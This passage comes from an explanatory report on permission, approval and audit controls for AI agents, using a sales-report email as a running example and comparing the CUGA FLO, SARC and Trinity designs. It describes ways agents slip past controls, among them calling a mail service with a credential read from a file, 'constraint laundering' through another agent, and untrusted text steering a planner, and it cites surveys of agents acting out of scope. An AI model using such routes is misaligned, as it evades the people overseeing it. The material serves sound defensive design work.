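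Narrower rules would probably help. Yan suggests that after several approvals for one recipient, the system could propose a rule that allows messages to that recipient but still asks about new recipients. For the sales report, the manager could allow reading the approved records, forbid email to any outsider except Alice, and keep the "ask" setting for the final message.

A system can also learn from past choices. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied what influences people's decisions about sharing data and built a model to predict them. A system could use such predictions to answer routine requests, but the manager would not actually have agreed to them. Yan's participants often approved what they had said they never would, which also shows how hard prediction can be.

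Brigham and colleagues built their Janus platform to compare ways of combining rules, predictions and questions. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios. Involving the user could significantly improve privacy and security, and AI help could make decisions less tiring, but no design was best in every situation. The users were simulated, so the study can't measure how quickly real people stop paying attention. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, which Yan notes may not fit a later case.

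Another way to save people's attention is to ask mainly about actions that nobody can undo. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, their trust in it, and their own time and fatigue. They also cared whether an action was reversible. Agent A can redraft the sales report, but the company can't take back the email to Alice. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel. A ten-minute delay before sending would give the manager a similar chance to stop the email, provided that the component releasing the queue checks for a cancellation first.

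## Combining the controls in a deployed system

The sales report depends on a database, an authorization server, a policy check and a mail service, and each enforces only part of what the manager wants. The company can keep them consistent by writing all the conditions in one permission record and deriving each component's settings from it.

### A permission record for the sales report

The record has one row for each step. A forbidden predecessor is an event that blocks the step if it has already happened in the same run.

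| Step | Principal | Data allowed | Recipients allowed | Forbidden predecessors | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Agent A, for the manager | Approved customer records | A and its model service | None | None beyond the grant |
| Draft | Agent A, for the manager | Approved customer records | B and the model service | A has opened the disputes file | None beyond the grant |
| Review | Agent B, for the manager | The draft, the manager's conditions and the totals behind the figures | A and the model service | B has written or edited the draft | None beyond the grant |
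| Send | Agent A, for the manager | The approved message and Alice's directory entry | Alice | Someone has edited the message since B's approval, A has opened the disputes file, or A has already sent a report | B's approval of the exact message |

The grant's version number, expiry time of 17:00 on Friday and maximum of one email apply to the whole run, so they go above the table. The model service counts as a recipient because using a hosted model discloses data to its provider.

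Enforcing the last row requires combining a delegated credential, data labels and a policy check. Someone still has to turn "the totals behind the figures" into a database query. No column in the record limits how much the prose reveals about one customer, so a person has to check that too.

### From registration to the end of a run

Before A or B gets a credential, the company registers each agent's owner, purpose and tools. B's entry lists tools for reading the draft and submitting a verdict, but no mail tool. The entry should also give the model and prompt versions, because a new model may follow the same instructions differently.

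Choosing the owner can be contentious. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, quoted in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), thinks the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, while the head of security should own the access limits and the means of stopping the agent. Under this division, if Bob received the sales report, the sales director would have to answer for it, even if a badly written mail rule caused it.

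Before release, a developer can check the workflow graph for a path that bypasses the review and confirm that the permitted agents can complete every step. The developer should then attempt what the record forbids, for example by addressing the report to Bob with a valid token, changing a figure after approval, or sending the email through a different tool. Each attempt that succeeds should become a permanent test, so a later change can't reopen the gap unnoticed.

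Suppose B approves the message at 15:10 and A corrects a typo at 15:20. The check before sending finds that the message no longer matches the approved version and returns it to B, who approves it again at 15:30. The extra review is a nuisance, but the check compares hashes, so it can't distinguish a corrected typo from an added customer. After the email goes out, the system revokes A's credential, deletes its copy of the records and keeps a log.

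### Records that an auditor can use

A log entry that reads "report sent to Alice" doesn't show whether A had permission to send it. In SARC, an architecture for controlling agents while they run, Besanson requires each entry to include

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C⟩

P is the chain of principals, here the manager and then A. The next three items identify the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out and the tool it used. The item auth is the authority that applied, such as authority to send one message to Alice. C lists the rules the system checked and their results.

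An ordinary program can check such a log against the rules without access to the model. For each action, the program tests whether the system checked every applicable rule in the right place and responded as the rule required, and whether the chain of authority is complete. The time this takes grows with the number of log entries multiplied by the number of rules.

Checking the log against the rules only covers actions that were logged. If an agent sends an email through a route that nobody logs, the remaining entries will still show no violations. The company should therefore compare the log with the mail service's own records to find emails that have no matching entry. A log that matches the rules also doesn't show that the rules were well written.

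When A delegates the review to B, Besanson wants B's entries kept in full beneath A's, because a summary such as "B approved" would omit which version B read and which rules applied.

Protection against later changes to the log seems rare. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering. It also distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. A log may show that A read a customer's letter before writing a sales figure without showing that the letter supports the figure.

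### How a restriction loses its meaning between layers

The manager's condition "only to Alice" changes form several times before it reaches the mail service:

| Layer | Form of the condition | Emails it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | "Send the report only to Alice" | The reviewed report to Alice |
| Permission record | Alice's directory entry | The reviewed report to whatever address the directory lists |
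| Policy check | A fixed address and the approved hash | The approved message to that address |
| Credential | Permission to send mail | Any message to anyone |

The broad credential isn't necessarily a fault, because another layer can supply the missing restriction. Write M for the emails the manager allows, and Lᵢ for those that control i allows. If a call has to pass n controls, the system is safe when

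L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ ⊆ M.

This must hold for every route to the mail service. The policy check and the credential together allow the usual mail tool to send only the approved message to the fixed address. If A can also read the credential from a file and call the mail service from a command line, only the credential restricts A on that route, so A can write to Bob. Testing only the usual mail tool would not reveal this problem.

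The first three layers can also become inconsistent with each other. If Alice changes jobs and the directory is updated, the policy check may still hold her old address. If that address now forwards to a colleague, every check passes and the colleague reads the report.

Delegation adds further ways around a restriction. Besanson calls it "constraint laundering" when an agent passes forbidden work to another agent that lacks the same restriction. SARC addresses this by passing every rule down the chain and evaluating it at the deepest level that has the necessary information. Suppose A hands the finished report to a separate mail agent. The mail agent can check the final list of recipients, but it has no list of approved customers, so the check against that list must happen at A's level. The mail agent could then change the text after A's check, so the approval must cover the exact message.

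Most companies also have to repeat the translation for several agent platforms. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 5% of organisations in its research use a single platform, while 43% use four or more.

### Three designs for the whole system

Several researchers have proposed complete systems of controls rather than single ones. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) describes CUGA FLO, which adds agents to a conventional process engine. SARC assigns each kind of rule to a point in the agent's cycle of choosing and acting. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, February 2026) proposes the Trinity Defense Architecture, which puts ordinary code between the model and everything it can affect.

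| Design | What it encodes | Where it enforces the limits | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUGA FLO | Order of steps, written policies, permitted changes of route | Process engine for the order, model for the written policies, outside code for changes of route | Two runs of one loan example |
| SARC | Rules with a source, class, condition, checkpoint and response | Before, during and after each action, with referral to a person | Simulated purchasing, without attacks |
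| Trinity | A fixed list of actions, data labels, separate privileges | Code outside the model | None, only targets |

CUGA FLO is working software with public code, SARC has a prototype log checker and a simulation, and Trinity is a proposal. None of them includes results from real use or from attacks.

#### CUGA FLO

A process engine runs a business process by following a BPMN diagram of its steps. In CUGA FLO, the engine pauses at chosen points and calls an agent. A task agent does the work of a step, a decision agent picks a branch, and a flow agent can change the route at marked transitions. Each agent receives a written policy. In a loan process, for example, the credit-checking agent's policy says that it must produce a score but must not approve or reject the loan.

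Fournier and Limonad give two loan applications as examples. Applicant 23 has a credit score of 0.6625, above the threshold of 0.6, and gets the loan. Applicant 4321 scores 0.82, but a policy on the transition to approval lists this applicant as restricted, so the flow agent redirects the case to rejection. The company can change that policy without redrawing the process.

The written policies are still instructions to a model, and Fournier and Limonad accept that they can't ensure an agent's reasoning follows them. Ordinary code provides a firmer control by checking the route changes the flow agent requests against a list of permitted ones, after the model has answered. In the loan example, the list permits skipping to a named task but forbids skipping the next one. The prohibition achieves little because skipping to a later task also skips everything in between. In a sales workflow with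 the same list and a marked transition after drafting, the flow agent could jump straight to sending.

Refusing a request can also cause problems, because the system replaces a forbidden change with a default action, such as continuing as normal. With that default, if the loan configuration had forbidden skipping to a named task, applicant 4321's case would have continued towards approval. For the sales report, the default should be to hold the email.

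#### SARC

SARC would reject CUGA FLO's way of blocking applicant 4321, because it doesn't let a strict rule exist only in a prompt. Each SARC rule states its source, class, condition, checkpoint and response. The restriction to Alice would be

⟨manager's grant, hard, recipients = {Alice}, before the call, block⟩.

Hard rules forbid an action, soft rules attach a cost to it, and escalation rules refer it to a person. Besanson also explains why a large penalty can't replace a hard rule. Suppose an agent gains G points for finishing a task by a risky route, loses M points if that route causes a leak, and gets nothing for playing safe. It scores better on average by taking the risk whenever the chance of a leak is below

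G / (G + M).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 99, the agent would accept any risk below 1%.

Escalation rules depend on having enough reviewers. Besanson models requests as a queue in which the average wait is

W = P / (cμ − λ),

where P is the chance that a request has to wait, c the number of reviewers, μ the requests each can handle per hour and λ the requests that arrive per hour. With two reviewers who take six minutes per request, the average wait is about 77 seconds when they are busy 42% of the time, but 26 minutes when they are busy 90% of the time. SARC refuses an action if nobody answers in time, so an overloaded team would block many legitimate emails.

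The simulation compared SARC with four alternatives on a purchasing task. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, new suppliers needed a review, and heavy spending within 24 hours was supposed to slow later purchases. The table gives average breaches per 1,000 orders over 50 runs.

| Set-up | Large orders without approval | Breaches of the spending limit | New suppliers without review |
|---|---|---|---|
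| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 |
| Filter on the model's output | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 |
| Rules in the workflow | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 |
| General policy engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 |

SARC did better on spending because only it had a rule that slows purchases after the limit. Besanson says a policy engine with the same rule would probably do about as well. The result therefore supports writing down a response to every condition, whichever software enforces it.

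In a further test, the checks missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time. SARC then let through 3.66 large orders per 1,000. The remaining violations appear to depend on both errors in the controls and how often violations could occur, although Besanson concludes that they depend only on the errors. Multiplying the original 26.8 by the combined failure rate of 14.5% gives 3.9, close to the simulated 3.66, so twice as many attempts would probably cause twice as many violations.

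#### Trinity

Trinity lets the model propose actions only from a fixed list, such as retrieving a document or sending an email. Ordinary code checks each proposal against the policy and turns permitted ones into tool calls. Labels limit where data can go. A planner reads untrusted documents without access to privileged tools, and the worker that has those tools receives only extracted fields or labelled summaries.

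Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can't guarantee that a model will separate instructions from data, because the model receives both as one stream of text and an attacker can imitate any wording. They only sketch a proof, and it assumes that for any boundary a model learns, some text can cross it. Even so, the advice to keep the final decision outside the model is consistent with the failures of written rules.

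They also state that no model output can cause a forbidden action if the code checks every action correctly, which is nearly true by definition. Writing the right rules is the difficult part, and two of Trinity's examples would fail on the sales report.

One rule requires the user's confirmation before an agent reads confidential data if its *most recent* input was untrusted. Suppose the agent reads an untrusted letter from a customer, looks up Alice in the company directory and then opens the confidential disputes file. Its most recent input came from the directory, which is trusted, so the rule doesn't require confirmation, even though the letter is still in the agent's context. A label that marks the whole context as untrusted once it includes the letter would avoid this.

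The other example puts "untrusted", "internal" and "confidential" on a single scale. A customer's letter can be both untrusted and confidential, so it needs two separate labels.

Unlike CaMeL's planner, Trinity's planner reads untrusted text, which can influence any proposal that the rules permit. Bhattarai and Vu aim for Trinity to allow no forbidden calls, block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and reduce completed tasks by less than 10%. Other researchers have tested similar parts separately, but those results don't show whether Trinity as a whole would meet these targets.

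### How far organisations have got

Companies can enforce much of the sales report's permission record with existing tools such as Microsoft's Agent Framework, Cedar and OAuth, but someone still has to make the tools' settings consistent with each other.

According to figures from October 2026, 70% of organisations let AI act without human approval, and 49% can audit every action an agent takes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that both figures come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, published by Illumio. Illumio sells software that limits connections between systems, so it benefits if companies worry that they lack such limits.

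Zorz reports that the 70% figure covers organisations that let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. It could include a company that had stopped requiring approval for one routine action but still required it for payments. While 84% said they could see how AI accessed data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action.

Only a quarter of respondents named explicitly defined permissions as one of their two main controls, though 69% agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Many companies apparently support limiting access more than they rely on explicit permissions to do it. Those that didn't name such permissions may still use them, since each company could name only two controls.

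BCG, a consulting firm, surveyed 302 people about security controls in March 2026 with the research company GLG. Only 17% were using guardrails for agents' actions. Estimates of how often agents exceed their limits vary widely. In Illumio's survey, 24% of respondents said that AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the research firm EMA. "Out of scope" may cover far more than "unauthorised", so neither figure gives a reliable rate of permission failures.

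### Legal requirements

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. For an email, that means a person must be able to intervene before the agent sends it.

Besanson translates this article into a rule for the purchasing agent. The system holds any order of at least €50,000 for up to 600 seconds so that a person can decide on it, and refuses the order if no decision arrives. Neither number comes from the Act, so the company has to choose and justify both. Besanson stresses that a system can follow its own rules perfectly without complying with the law.

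The EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a permission record. Besanson connects limits on tools to Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties depend on what the system is for. The loan example is probably high-risk because the high-risk categories include access to essential services, but the sales report probably isn't. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so companies should check the dates in the current text. EU data protection law applies to personal data in customer records whether or not the system is high-risk. It limits the use of that data to specified purposes and to what those purposes require.

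Financial firms may also have to make a named person accountable for the results of AI. Nandakumara says that the UK's senior managers regime and the Australian regulator APRA both expect this. On that reading, the owner listed in a bank's register of agents should be a person rather than a department.
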